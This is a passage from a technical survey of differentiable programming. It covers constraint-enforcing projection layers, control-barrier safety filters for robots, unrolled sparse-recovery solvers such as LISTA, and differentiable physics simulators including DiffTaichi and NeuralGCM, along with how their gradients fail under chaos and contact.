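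They tested the layer on a benchmark in which a network must find low-cost solutions to problems with up to 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. A solution counted as correct if it violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and its cost was within 5% of a conventional solver's. The network with the layer solved the vast majority correctly. They also tested DC3, a 2021 method that computes some outputs from others to satisfy the equalities, then takes gradient steps to reduce the remaining violations. On the large problems, DC3's training diverged with its default settings, and even after they retuned it, its violations and costs were too high to be useful. When they replaced their own projection with a general-purpose differentiable solver, training on the large problems took about 14 hours.

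Grontas and colleagues also used the layer to plan routes for fleets of vehicles, in one case with about 9,000 variables, far above the limit Amos and Kolter gave in 2017. The layer enforces each vehicle's equations of motion and its limits on position, speed and acceleration. It doesn't prevent collisions, because the set of collision-free routes isn't convex. Grontas and colleagues leave collision avoidance to future work.

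Newer layers relax some of these conditions. *CAffNet* (2026) allows any number of linear constraints, including redundant ones, and gives the same projection as HardNet in a special case. *HardNet++* (2026) handles curved constraints with repeated corrections. Under its assumptions, the violation shrinks exponentially with the number of corrections, so after a fixed number it is small but may not be zero. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers know less about how close training brings such networks to the best solution, especially when the layer changes the raw output a lot. The vanishing gradient in the (3, 1) example is one way they can fall short.

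### Safety filters

For a moving machine, a safe position now is not enough. A car one metre from a wall hasn't hit anything, but at 20 metres per second it will. A control barrier function turns the condition on future positions into a limit on the present command. It is a function B of the machine's state that is positive or zero only in safe states, and the controller must keep

rate of change of B ≥ −αB,

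with α a positive number. Close to the edge of the safe region, B may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

For a car that must stop before a line, B is the distance to the line, which shrinks at the car's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αB. With α = 0.5 per second, the car may drive at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away and up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, and it never crosses the line. When a machine's motion depends linearly on its commands, the condition is a linear limit on those commands, so a projection layer can enforce it.

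The conventional filter changes an existing controller's command as little as possible at each moment, so it can't improve the route as a whole. Min and Azizan trained a network, with their layer at the end, to correct the controller's commands. They did this by simulating whole trajectories of a wheeled robot that had to get around two elliptical obstacles. The violations in the table are summed over a trajectory.

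| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional filter | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| Plain network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.2 ms |
| Network with penalties | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 | 15.7 ms |
| Network with HardNet layer | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |

Joint training cut the cost of safe driving by 45% compared with the conventional filter. The guarantee raised the cost by about 8% compared with penalties. The plotted routes of the penalty network and DC3 also went around the obstacles, but they broke the barrier condition, which is stricter than avoiding collisions. The experiment assumed the equations of motion were known exactly.

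Barrier conditions tend to make machines too cautious. In *BarrierNet*, Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021) made the conditions trainable, so that they adapt to the surroundings, and put them in a differentiable quadratic program. They tested the layer on merging traffic and on robots moving in two and three dimensions, and report that the safety guarantee still holds. The car example shows why. If a network chooses α, the car brakes earlier or later, but for any positive α it never crosses the line. Training the limit in the projection was different, because a higher limit allowed a higher output. The guarantee assumes that the controller reacts continuously. If it updates the speed only every half second, the remaining distance is multiplied by 1 − α/2 each time, and the car crosses the line if α is above 2.

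All these layers enforce the constraint they receive, so a wrong measurement can make them fail, just as the misplaced wall made the drone's planner fail. Suppose a camera places the line two metres too far away. The layer then limits the speed to 0.5 times the wrong distance, so the car may still be driving at 1 metre per second when it reaches the real line. It can then stop almost two metres beyond the line, even though the layer satisfied its constraint at every moment. If the camera's errors produce contradictory limits, no command is allowed and the proofs no longer apply.

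Joint training can cause this kind of error. When the speed limit is active, the derivative of the car's speed with respect to the estimated distance is α, while the derivative with respect to the network's preferred speed is zero. So if faster driving lowers the loss, gradient descent can teach the vision network to overestimate distances. Engineers can counter this by adding a loss that compares the estimated distance with a laser rangefinder measurement, or by keeping the vision network's weights fixed while they train the controller.

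## Iterative algorithms with trained steps

The solvers in the last section run until the answer stops changing, but some programs, such as controllers, may have only milliseconds for each problem, enough for perhaps a dozen updates. With unrolling, engineers treat each of those updates as a network layer and train its parameters to make the last layer's output as accurate as possible. Most of what researchers know about how this affects an algorithm's guarantees comes from one problem, sparse recovery.

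### Sparse recovery and ISTA

Medical scanners often take fewer measurements than there are values in the image they reconstruct. In the simplest model, b = Ax* + noise, where x* is the unknown signal with n entries, b holds the m measurements, and A is a known m × n matrix. If m is smaller than n, infinitely many signals fit the measurements. The problem becomes solvable if the signal is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (Scarlett, Heckel and colleagues, 2022) surveys results showing that a number of measurements proportional to s log(n/s) is enough for a signal with s non-zero entries.

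A standard method, the Lasso, chooses x to minimise

½|b − Ax|² + λ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

The first term measures the misfit between Ax and b, and the second, weighted by λ, pulls the entries of x toward zero. For example, if A = 1, b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cost is lowest at x = 0.8.

ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, solves the Lasso by repeating

x ← soft(x + (1/L)Aᵀ(b − Ax), λ/L).

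The first argument of soft(v, θ) is the result of a gradient step on the misfit. The function then moves each entry of v towards zero by θ, and sets entries smaller than θ in magnitude to zero. L is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, the greatest factor by which A can stretch the squared length of a vector.

Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, explain why a step of 1/L is safe. The term that makes the cost hard to minimise is ‖Ad‖², where d is the change in x. Replacing it with L‖d‖² gives a simpler cost that equals the true one at the current x and is never below it. An ISTA step of 1/L minimises this simpler cost exactly, so the true cost can't rise. In the example, L is 1 and ISTA reaches 0.8 in a single step. With a step of 2.5, it would alternate between 0 and 2 forever.

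Starting from zero, ISTA brings the Lasso objective within L|x̂|²/(2t) of its minimum after t steps, where x̂ is the Lasso solution. This bound holds for every b, but making the gap ten times smaller can take ten times as many steps. FISTA, an accelerated version, improves the rate to 1/t². The ISTA proof assumes that each step uses Aᵀ itself, a step size of at most 1/L, and a threshold of λ times the step size.

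### LISTA

Multiplying out the ISTA formula gives

x ← soft(W₁b + W₂x, θ), with W₁ = Aᵀ/L, W₂ = I − AᵀA/L and θ = λ/L,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinear function, which is also what a neural network layer computes. In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun stacked a fixed number of these layers and trained the matrices on examples. They called the network LISTA, for learned ISTA. It reached a given accuracy about 20 times faster than accelerated ISTA, as Monga, Li and Eldar (2019) recount in *Algorithm Unrolling*. The original network used the same matrices in every layer, while later versions train separate ones.

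LISTA can specialise because it only has to work for one matrix A and one kind of signal, whereas ISTA has to work for every possible b. Training usually minimises the squared distance between the last layer's output and the true signal. The curse of unrolling is not an obstacle, because training needs the derivative of the truncated network's output rather than of the exact solution.

Unconstrained training drops all three of the proof's assumptions. W₁ need not be a multiple of Aᵀ, W₂ need not match W₁, and the threshold can take any value, so no objective function is guaranteed to decrease from layer to layer. The training loss measures only the average error on signals like those in the training set.

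### What convergence requires of the weights

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, asked what a LISTA network must look like if its output approaches the true signal as the number of layers grows. They assume that there is no noise, that the matrices W₂ stay bounded, and that the network converges uniformly over all signals of limited size with at most s non-zero entries, where s is at least 2. They prove that in the deep layers

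W₂ − (I − W₁A) → 0 and θ → 0.

A one-dimensional case with A = 1 shows why. A very deep layer has to leave a correct answer unchanged. For a signal of 1, this requires W₁ + W₂ − θ = 1, and for a signal of 2, it requires 2W₁ + 2W₂ − θ = 2. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives W₁ + W₂ = 1, so θ = 0. The general proof also doubles the signal.

The result suggests imposing the coupling W₂ = I − W₁A on every layer from the start. With W₁ written as Wᵀ, the layer becomes

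x ← soft(x + Wᵀ(b − Ax), θ).

Like ISTA, the coupled layer corrects x only in response to the remaining misfit. Chen and colleagues prove that if the signals are sparse enough, there are weights and thresholds for which the error shrinks by at least a constant factor with every layer, down to a level set by the noise. ISTA in general achieves this behavior, called linear convergence, only after the set of non-zero entries stops changing.

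The proof constructs W so that each column has an inner product of 1 with the matching column of A, and its largest inner product with any other column, μ, is as small as possible. The remaining error then changes an entry that should be zero by at most μ times the total error. Setting the threshold to that amount keeps all such entries at zero, and the threshold can fall as the error falls. Without noise, each layer multiplies the bound on the total error by (2s − 1)μ, so the bound shrinks only if s is less than (1 + 1/μ)/2.

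In the Lasso, the penalty shrinks the answer, so in the example it is 0.8 although the noise-free signal is 1. Ablin and colleagues studied networks that solve the Lasso. They write the layer as

x ← soft(x + αWᵀ(b − Ax), βλ),

with one step parameter α for the gradient and another, β, for the threshold. They prove that if a layer leaves every Lasso solution in place, then αW = βA, which makes it an ISTA step of size β. In the example, with W = 1 and both parameters at 0.5, the layer moves 0.8 up to 0.9 and back down by 0.1, so it stays at 0.8. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.7, the threshold is 0.14 and the layer moves 0.8 to 0.76. Many such layers in a row would settle at 0.72, the correct answer for a penalty of 0.28. The network would be solving a different problem, and its output would not reveal this.

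Their main theorem extends the result to whole networks. If the parameters converge as the number of layers grows, and the outputs converge to the Lasso solutions uniformly over inputs of a standard scale, the deepest layers become ISTA steps with a learned step size. Both theorems describe the limit of infinitely many layers, so they do not constrain the early layers of a real network.

### What training found

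Gradient descent may not find good parameters even when they exist. For example, Ablin and colleagues prove that the best possible network trained on the Lasso cost is on average at least as good as ISTA with the same number of steps, because ISTA's own parameters are among the choices. But training isn't guaranteed to reach that network, so experiments have to show whether trained networks do as well.

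Chen and colleagues trained 16-layer networks to recover signals with 500 entries from 250 measurements. In the plain LISTA network without noise, the thresholds and the gap between W₂ and I − W₁A both shrank towards zero in the deeper layers, although the training did not require this. The coupled network matched the plain one's final accuracy with about a third of the parameters, and its intermediate layers were more accurate. Its error fell exponentially with depth when there was no noise, but levelled off when there was.

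They present this as support for their convergence theorem, but the parameters constructed in the proof don't cover the experiment. For a matrix of this size, μ can't be lower than about 0.045, because WᵀA has 500 ones on its diagonal and a rank of at most 250. So the construction works only for signals with at most 11 non-zero entries, and the test signals had 50 on average. Training found good parameters in a case where the proof doesn't show that they exist.

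Ablin and colleagues trained a 40-layer network on a small Lasso problem with 10 measurements and 20 unknowns. In its deep layers, the difference between αW and βA fell towards zero, so the last layers had learned only a step size.

The assumptions fail on photographs because image patches are not exactly sparse. Chen and colleagues still got good results by combining the coupling with a rule that exempts the largest entries from the threshold. With 60% as many measurements as pixels, their network scored 36.39 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, compared with 35.99 for plain LISTA, 33.16 for the classical solver TVAL3 and 32.44 for a general-purpose network. A lead of three decibels means roughly half the squared error. The general-purpose network did worse than the classical solver, so in this test the structure borrowed from ISTA helped more than learning alone.

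### Training only step sizes and thresholds

If deep layers end up as ISTA steps, engineers can train far fewer parameters. Ablin and colleagues' Step-LISTA keeps A and trains only one step size per layer. When x has few non-zero entries, steps can be longer than 1/L, because only the matching columns of A matter and these stretch vectors less than the whole matrix does. For a large random matrix with four times as many columns as rows, and 5% of the columns in use, their formula allows steps of about 4.3/L.

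Another network, ALISTA (2019), computes W from A before training, by making the squared entries of WᵀA as small as possible in total while keeping its diagonal at 1. Training then sets only a step size γ and a threshold θ in each layer:

x ← soft(x + γWᵀ(b − Ax), θ).

The table counts the trained numbers for a problem with 250 measurements, 500 unknowns and 16 layers.

| Network | Matrix in each step | Trained numbers |
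|---|---|---|
| LISTA, separate layers | Two trained matrices | 6,000,016 |
| Coupled LISTA | One trained matrix | 2,000,016 |
| ALISTA | Computed from A | 32 |
| Step-LISTA | A itself | 16 |

Every trained number in the last two networks is a step size or a threshold, which an engineer can compare with the classical 1/L. The two networks suit different goals. ALISTA can converge to the true signal but not to the Lasso solution, because its W isn't aligned with A. When Ablin and colleagues trained it on the Lasso cost, it failed to converge, as their theorem predicts, so it needs training examples with known true signals. Step-LISTA can learn from measurements alone. In Ablin and colleagues' tests, it was the best network at a penalty of 0.8, where solutions are very sparse. At 0.1, the solutions were less sparse, which left little room for longer steps, and full LISTA did best.

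Chen, Liu and colleagues, who had proved the coupling theorem, removed ALISTA's limitation in *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA* (2021) by choosing W so that the step follows the gradient of a modified misfit. Instead of training the thresholds directly, their network, HyperLISTA, calculates each one from the current misfit, which serves as an estimate of the remaining error. This resembles the 2018 proof, where the threshold follows the worst possible error, but it adapts to the individual signal. HyperLISTA has only three numbers to tune, yet it did almost as well as the best LISTA networks on familiar kinds of signals, and better when the sparsity or the size of the entries differed from training.

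### Falling back on a classical step

The theorems describe the form a convergent network must have, but an engineer needs a guarantee for the trained network. One option is to check each learned step and replace it with a classical one if it fails the check. Suppose x = 0.8 in the earlier example, and a layer outputs 0.76. The Lasso cost would rise from 0.18 to 0.1808, so the program would reject that value and take an ISTA step, which leaves x at 0.8.

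Ablin and colleagues prove that such a scheme works for Oracle-ISTA, a method without any learning. It tries the longer step that the current non-zero entries allow. If that step makes any other entry non-zero, it may not lower the cost, so the program takes the ordinary step of 1/L instead. The cost falls at every iteration, and if the Lasso has a unique solution, the program converges to it. Heaton and colleagues (2023) apply this kind of safeguard to learned solvers. The safeguard requires a classical method that converges on the problem, and the checks take time.

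Banert and colleagues (2024) instead keep the learned updates close to an algorithm that is known to converge, much like the drone's limited corrections in the first section. With a step size of 0.5, the one-dimensional ISTA halves the distance to 0.8 at each iteration. If a network can add a correction of at most 0.02 to every iteration, the answer ends up within 0.04 of 0.8. If the allowed correction shrinks to zero over the iterations, the answer converges to 0.8 whatever the network's weights are.

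*Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (Sambharya, Bok and colleagues, 2025) points out two weaknesses of both approaches. The guarantees hold only in the limit, so they don't bound the error after a dozen steps. The methods also typically require every step to make progress, although a sequence of steps can do better if some of them don't.

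For example, suppose gradient descent has to minimise ½ux² for an unknown u between 1 and 10. The best constant step size is 0.18, and two steps of that size reduce the distance to the minimum to at most 67% of its starting value. Steps of 0.115 and then 0.431 reduce it to at most about 50%, but the second step on its own can more than triple the distance, so a rule that checks each step separately could reject that step.

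### Certifying the worst case during training

Sambharya and colleagues therefore certify the whole sequence. They train step sizes and momentum values, the numbers that set how much of the previous change each step adds. For a given sequence of K steps, they look for the worst case among all functions in a class, such as convex functions whose curvature is at most L, and all starting points at a limited distance from the solution. This search becomes a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem whose unknown is a matrix. Its answer is a number Γ such that, for every problem in the class,

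error after K steps ≤ Γ × (starting distance)².

The training loss is the average error on the training problems plus a penalty when Γ exceeds a chosen target. Its gradient requires the derivative of the semidefinite program's answer, which the convex optimisation layers from the last section compute. The penalty only brings Γ close to the target, so solving the program once more for the final steps, after training, gives the guarantee. This value depends on the parameters, but an engineer can read it before using the solver.

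Each experiment used only ten problems for training and 1,000 others for testing. The semidefinite program grows with the number of steps but not with the number of variables. The certificate can be pessimistic because it covers functions the solver will never be used on. It also assumes the engineer has specified the function class correctly. If u were 12 in the two-step example, outside the assumed range, the same steps would increase the distance by 59%.

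### Guarantees that hold on average

A looser method leaves the form of the update open and trains each layer to improve the answer. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) uses two networks for problems with constraints. One proposes a solution for given constraint multipliers, and the other updates the multipliers. The solution gets closer to optimal as a certain gradient approaches zero. Training requires each layer of the first network to reduce this gradient to at most a fraction α of its previous size, on average over the training problems. A similar rule requires the second network's layers to reduce the constraint violations.

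The resulting guarantee has a floor. Hadou and Ribeiro assume that each layer meets its condition with probability 1 − δ, up to an error ζ, and that the gradient's size never exceeds M. The expected size after K layers is then at most

(1 − δ)ᴷαᴷ × (initial size) + (ζ + δM/(1 − δ))/(1 − α).

The first term vanishes as layers are added, but the second remains. If α = 0.8, ζ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and M = 1, the second term is 0.31, so layers that fail one time in twenty leave a large possible error at any depth. Reducing δ to 0.001 lowers this floor to 0.055. The floor rises if the multipliers in use differ from those in training. The proof for the two networks together also requires a strongly convex objective, enough training data and networks able to represent good updates. In the experiments, the descent conditions improved both the final answers and the results on unfamiliar problems.

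Statistical bounds also concern averages and don't require any individual layer to improve the answer. In *Deep FlexQP*, Oshin, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) start from a solver for quadratic programs that replaces constraints with penalties. They prove that the relaxed problem has the same solution as the original if the original has a solution and each penalty is at least as large as the corresponding multiplier. In the last section's example, the limit z ≤ 2 had a multiplier of 1, so a penalty of 0.5 per unit was too small. Small recurrent networks choose the penalties and other settings as the solver runs, and their training loss includes the true multipliers to steer the penalties above them. If a learned penalty is still too small, the solver will break that constraint.

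Because training doesn't guarantee performance on new problems, they calculate a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the solver's average error on such problems with high probability. The bound assumes that the new problems are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training problems. Sambharya and colleagues object that this is often unrealistic in control, where each problem follows from the previous one, and that the solver can still have an arbitrarily large error on a single problem. With an average error of 0.01, one problem in a thousand could have an error of 10.

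This matters most when the solver serves as a safety filter. Oshin and colleagues report that Deep FlexQP had over 70% fewer safety violations and completed 43% more tasks than existing methods. A bound on the average does not rule out the remaining violations.

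## Physics simulators and the failures of their gradients

A physics simulator resembles an unrolled algorithm because it repeats one update many times. But the update comes from the laws of motion, and engineers usually want to keep it fixed during training. They train the uncertain parts around it, such as the stiffness of a spring or the network that controls a robot's motors. A simulation may also run for thousands of steps instead of a dozen, and the derivative of such a long program can be enormous or wrong even when the simulation is accurate.

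### Differentiating a simulator step by step

Take a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness k. If x is its distance from the rest position and v its velocity, a simulator with time steps of 0.1 repeats

v ← v − 0.1kx

x ← x + 0.1v.

Suppose the mass starts at x = 1 with no velocity, and k is 1. The table shows two steps, with the values running from top to bottom and the derivatives from bottom to top, as before.

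| Quantity | Value | Derivative of the final position with respect to it |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity after step 1 | −0.1 | 0.199 |
| Position after step 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Velocity after step 2 | −0.199 | 0.1 |
| Position after step 2 | 0.9701 | 1 |

Both steps use the stiffness k, so both contribute to the derivative with respect to k. The first contributes 0.199 × (−0.1 × 1) = −0.0199 and the second 0.1 × (−0.1 × 0.99) = −0.0099, for a total of −0.0298. If a real mass was at 0.96 at that moment, gradient descent raises k to 1.34, where the simulated position matches. Engineers fit masses and friction coefficients in the same way. If a network computes a motor force at every step, the backward run continues from the physics into the network's weights.

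Hu, Anderson and colleagues (2019) presented *DiffTaichi*, a programming language for such simulators. Its compiler writes a backward version of each function in the simulator. The software keeps a short log of which functions ran, then runs their backward versions in reverse order. For a soft robot made of 6,400 particles, the DiffTaichi program had 110 lines and took 0.26 milliseconds. A hand-written version for graphics cards took 0.24 milliseconds but had 460 lines, and a TensorFlow version took 48.9 milliseconds. In another of their simulators, a robot controlled by a neural network learned to walk in 20 iterations of gradient descent.

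Their introductory example shows that gradient descent optimizes only the quantity in the loss. Three masses joined by three springs form a triangle, and the target is an area of 0.2 after 1,024 steps. Training increased the springs' rest lengths from 0.1, 0.1 and 0.14 to 0.600, 0.600 and 0.529. A triangle with those sides has an area of only 0.14, so the springs must be stretched at step 1,024 to meet the target.

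Hu and colleagues save memory with a simple form of checkpointing that stores the first state of each segment of the simulation. A simulation of 1,024 steps, split into 32 segments of 32 steps, needs about 64 stored states, but the program computes each step twice.

Several other tools have appeared since. *Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts* (Zhong, Han and Brikis, 2022) lists Brax, Warp, Dojo and Nimble Physics among the open-source projects. *A Review of Differentiable Simulators* (2024) compares eleven simulators, all of which work from Python and can run on graphics cards. It describes DiffTaichi as a way to compute gradients of moving systems rather than a general-purpose physics engine. DiffTaichi doesn't read the usual robot file formats, so users have to define a robot's joints in code.

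### NeuralGCM, a weather model trained through its equations

Modellers can also use a simulator to train a network that supplies what the simulator's equations leave out. A general circulation model, for example, solves the equations of air flow on a grid covering the globe. The grid is too coarse for processes such as cloud formation, so modellers represent these with hand-tuned approximate formulas.

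*Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024) replaced the formulas with a network. The fixed core of its model, NeuralGCM, computes how wind, temperature, pressure and water change under gravity and the Earth's rotation. The network takes one vertical column of air at a time, with the same weights everywhere, and estimates the effect of clouds, radiation, precipitation and small-scale motion on that column. The solver adds the two effects and moves the weather forward in time. Learned corrections also help convert weather data into the model's coordinates and back.

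In earlier hybrid models, researchers trained the network on its own and then put it into the weather model. This training doesn't account for the effects of the network's own errors on the simulation, and the combined model can become unstable or drift. Kochkov and colleagues trained NeuralGCM by running the whole model forward and comparing it with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European forecasting centre ECMWF. They began with six-hour forecasts and gradually extended them to five days, because early in training the model was neither accurate nor stable over several days. The gradients passed through hundreds of simulation steps.

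NeuralGCM was tested on 732 forecasts for 2020, a year left out of training. For the first one to three days, NeuralGCM with a grid spacing of 0.7° and GraphCast, a pure neural network, had the smallest errors. A second version of NeuralGCM, with a spacing of 1.4°, makes an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ by random variations. It had lower errors than ECMWF's ensemble for almost all variables, heights and forecast lengths. NeuralGCM's single forecasts were sharper than those of pure networks but blurrier than those of ECMWF's conventional model. Its winds also stayed closer than GraphCast's to the balance between the main forces in the mid-latitudes, although ECMWF's model did slightly better.

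The group then ran the model with recorded sea temperatures for much longer than the three days used to train that version. The table compares one simulated year with X-SHiELD, a conventional model detailed enough to simulate large clouds, and with the average of past years.

| Measure | NeuralGCM | X-SHiELD | Average of past years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in global mean temperature | 0.16 K | not compared | 0.45 K |
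| Error in atmospheric water | 1.09 mm | 1.74 mm | 1.36 mm |
| Tropical cyclones (86 in ERA5) | 83 | 40 | not compared |

The comparison slightly favours NeuralGCM, because it was both trained on ERA5 and evaluated against it. NeuralGCM also needs far less computing power. In 24 hours, its 1.4° model simulates 70,000 days on a single chip, while X-SHiELD simulates 19 days on 13,824 processor cores.

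The fixed core did not guarantee that the model would be stable. The model finished 35 of 37 two-year runs, but only 22 of 37 forty-year runs on a coarser grid, and the group's good results for temperature trends over those decades cover only those 22 runs. The model also responded plausibly when the group raised sea temperatures by one or two degrees, but not by four, which was far outside its training data.

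The model preserves physical structure better in its layout than in its budgets. Since only the core moves air sideways, we can separate what the winds carried into a column from what the network added, which isn't possible in a single large network. But the network outputs rates of change directly, including those of water. The group interprets the net water it removes from a column as precipitation minus evaporation, so the water budget balances by definition, whatever the network does, and the model can't separate rain from evaporation. The network could instead output flows between neighbouring layers of air. Water leaving one layer would then enter the next, so the network could add or remove water only at the top and bottom of the column, for any weights. Kochkov and colleagues list adherence to physical constraints as an open problem for machine-learned climate models, alongside instability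 and drift.

Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026), in *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, trained the next version of NeuralGCM directly on satellite measurements of rainfall, which requires passing gradients from the rainfall back through the simulated weather. With a grid spacing of 2.8°, the model's precipitation forecasts beat those of the ECMWF ensemble, and in climate runs it simulated precipitation substantially better than existing circulation models.

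### Chaos

Long simulations can make gradients explode. A one-line program, the logistic map, is enough to show this:

x ← 4x(1 − x).

The map x → 4x(1 − x) keeps any number between 0 and 1 in that range. If we write x as sin²φ, the new value is 4 sin²φ cos²φ, which equals sin²(2φ), so each step doubles φ and any small error in it. After 50 steps the error has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and the derivative of the last x with respect to the first is typically about this large.

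The derivative is correct but useless for training. A change of 10⁻¹⁶ in the starting value, about the smallest that a computer's usual number format can represent, changes the result by about 0.1. So if a network chose the starting value, a gradient step would land on a value whose outcome is unrelated to the current one.

Averaging over noisy runs gives a sensible loss, but its gradient is still hard to estimate from exact derivatives. If we add a little random noise to the starting value, the average result after 50 steps is about 0.5 almost wherever we start, so the true slope of the average is close to zero. Averaging the exact derivatives of many runs would eventually give this slope, but each derivative is around 10¹⁵ in size, so reducing the error to 0.1 would take roughly 10³² runs. The noise-based estimate used earlier for black-box solvers needs only the results of the runs, which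 stay between 0 and 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, and after subtracting 0.5 from each result, it reaches the same accuracy in about 125,000 runs.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, found the same pattern in Brax, where a network had to make an ant-like robot run. With all random numbers fixed, the loss varied smoothly with the weights over a few simulation steps but was jagged over many. Averaging over the network's random choices made the loss smooth again, but the variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps. Each step multiplies the gradient by the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. If that matrix typically has an eigenvalue with magnitude greater than one, the product explodes. When Metz and colleagues shrank the network's starting weights to a hundredth, the eigenvalues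 stayed close to one and the gradients stopped growing, so whether the gradients explode depends on the current weights.

They tried the usual remedies on a 400-step version of the task. Clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, didn't produce a working controller at any setting. Truncation splits the backward run into segments, which limits how many of these matrices are multiplied together. With short segments, the robot learned to lunge a small distance and stay on its feet, and with long ones it learned nothing. It walked only for a narrow range of lengths in between. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that doesn't use simulator gradients, easily beat both remedies.

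Truncation discards the long-term effects of an action, and some quantities have no other effects. A ball's starting height affects its final height only through all the steps in between, so if the program cuts the chain of derivatives even once, the derivative with respect to the starting height is zero. A controller's weights still get a gradient, because the controller acts at every step and the gradient from the next few steps is kept.

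Gradients work when small changes to a simulation fade or grow slowly. Metz and colleagues simulated disks of two sizes settling into a tight packing, and differentiated the final energy with respect to the diameter of the smaller disks. From random starting positions, a small change could lead to a completely different packing, and the variance of the gradients grew quickly. Earlier work had tuned the diameter successfully by starting close to a stable packing, where small changes lead to the same result. NeuralGCM's gradients probably work for a similar reason. Its training covers hundreds of steps, but each is short, and weather forecasts are still informative after five days, so nearby states haven't fully separated by then.

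### Contact

A collision can make the computed derivative wrong even in a simulation that isn't chaotic. Suppose a ball starts at height h, moves down at speed 1 with no gravity, and bounces off the floor without losing speed. It reaches the floor at time h and rises for the remaining 3 − h seconds, so its height at time 3 is 3 − h. The correct derivative of that final height with respect to h is −1.

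A simple simulator moves the ball by its velocity times 0.1 at each step and reverses the velocity if the ball is at or below the floor. Starting from 0.95, the ball takes 10 steps down to −0.05 and then 20 steps up to 1.95.

| Starting height | Exact final height | Simulated final height |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 2.09 | 1.91 |
| 0.95 | 2.05 | 1.95 |
| 0.99 | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| 1.01 | 1.99 | 1.81 |
| 1.05 | 1.95 | 1.85 |
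| 1.09 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

While the number of downward steps stays the same, raising the starting height h by 0.04 raises the final height by 0.04. When h goes just above 1.00, the ball needs an eleventh downward step, and the final height drops by 0.2. The simulated final height is therefore a sawtooth that follows the falling line 3 − h. Automatic differentiation gives the slope of the teeth, which is +1 everywhere, and misses the drops between them. Shorter time steps make the teeth smaller without changing their slope. With steps of 0.001, the final height is correct to within 0.002, but the derivative still has the wrong sign.

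Hu and colleagues discovered this in their rigid-body simulator and addressed it by computing the time of impact within the step. If the ball starts a step at height x and would end it below the floor, it reaches the floor after x seconds and rises for the remaining 0.1 − x seconds, so it ends the step at height 0.1 − x. The derivative of this height with respect to x is −1, and in this example the simulated final height becomes exactly 3 − h.

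The correction hardly changes an ordinary simulation, because the old positions were already accurate. But it made a large difference to training, which Hu and colleagues repeated five times for robots made of springs and five times for robots made of rigid parts. A controller trained with the correction also worked in the simulator without it, so a simulator can be accurate enough to run a robot but unsuitable for training one.

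How well this carries over depends on how a simulator handles contact. Zhong, Han and Brikis compared four approaches. The first solves a system of conditions in which either the gap or the force between two bodies is zero, much like the multiplier equation for the projection layer. The second treats contact as a convex optimisation problem, the third puts stiff springs between overlapping bodies, and the fourth pushes the bodies apart and calculates their velocities from the change in position. The researchers used the gradients from each approach to learn control strategies for problems where a formula gives the best solution, and they report that the gradients were not always correct.

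The ball is an easy case because the floor always pushes straight up. When two billiard balls collide, a small change in the position of one also changes the direction of the push. Zhong, Han and Dey (2023), in *Improving Gradient Computation for Differentiable Physics Simulation with Contacts*, found that existing methods gave inaccurate gradients whenever this direction could change, as it generally can when both bodies move. In two control problems, their time-of-impact method learned the sequence of commands from the exact solution, but the existing methods did not.

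### Right values and wrong derivatives

Like the bounce program, some code computes an almost correct value and a wrong derivative, often because of an if-statement. DiffTaichi's compiler turns each if-statement into a selection between two values before it differentiates the program. The gradient flows into the selected value but not into the condition. Blondel and Roulet likewise treat the derivative through a branch's values separately from the derivative through its condition. One can obtain the derivative through the condition by relaxing the condition, like the discrete choices in the section on sorting.

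Some of these errors occur only at single points. A program that returns 0 if x is 0, and x otherwise, always returns x. But at x = 0, the software differentiates the constant 0 and gets 0 instead of 1. The same happens with max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), which also equals x, if the software follows the common convention that the derivative of max(x, 0) at zero is 0. A random number almost never lands exactly on such a point, but zero is a common value in physics. For example, a block resting on a table has a velocity of 0 and a gap of 0 beneath it.

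Other errors cover a range of inputs. Suppose a program finds the square root of a by improving a guess until its square is within 0.001 of a. If the first guess is 2, the loop stops before its first update for every a between 3.999 and 4.001. The program then returns 2, a constant with derivative 0, although the correct derivative is about 1/4. Engineers who start a solver from its previous answer to save time can run into the same problem if they differentiate through its updates. Implicit differentiation avoids it by working from the equation x² = a, which gives the derivative as 1/(2x), or 1/4 at x = 2, however many updates the solver made. DiffTaichi also lets programmers replace a function's automatic derivative with one of their own.

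Numerical differentiation can expose such errors if the change in the input is large enough. In the table for the ball, moving the start from 0.95 to 1.05 changes the finish by −0.1, a slope of −1. Moving it only from 0.95 to 0.99 gives a slope of +1, the same wrong answer as automatic differentiation.

### Jumps and gradient-free estimates

Computing the exact moment of a collision doesn't help if a small change decides whether the collision happens. Hu and colleagues describe a tilted box that falls to the ground. A slight rotation can change which corner hits first, and with friction this makes the final position jump. In their billiards simulation, the white ball hit nothing at most starting angles, so the loss was the same for all of them and its gradient was zero.

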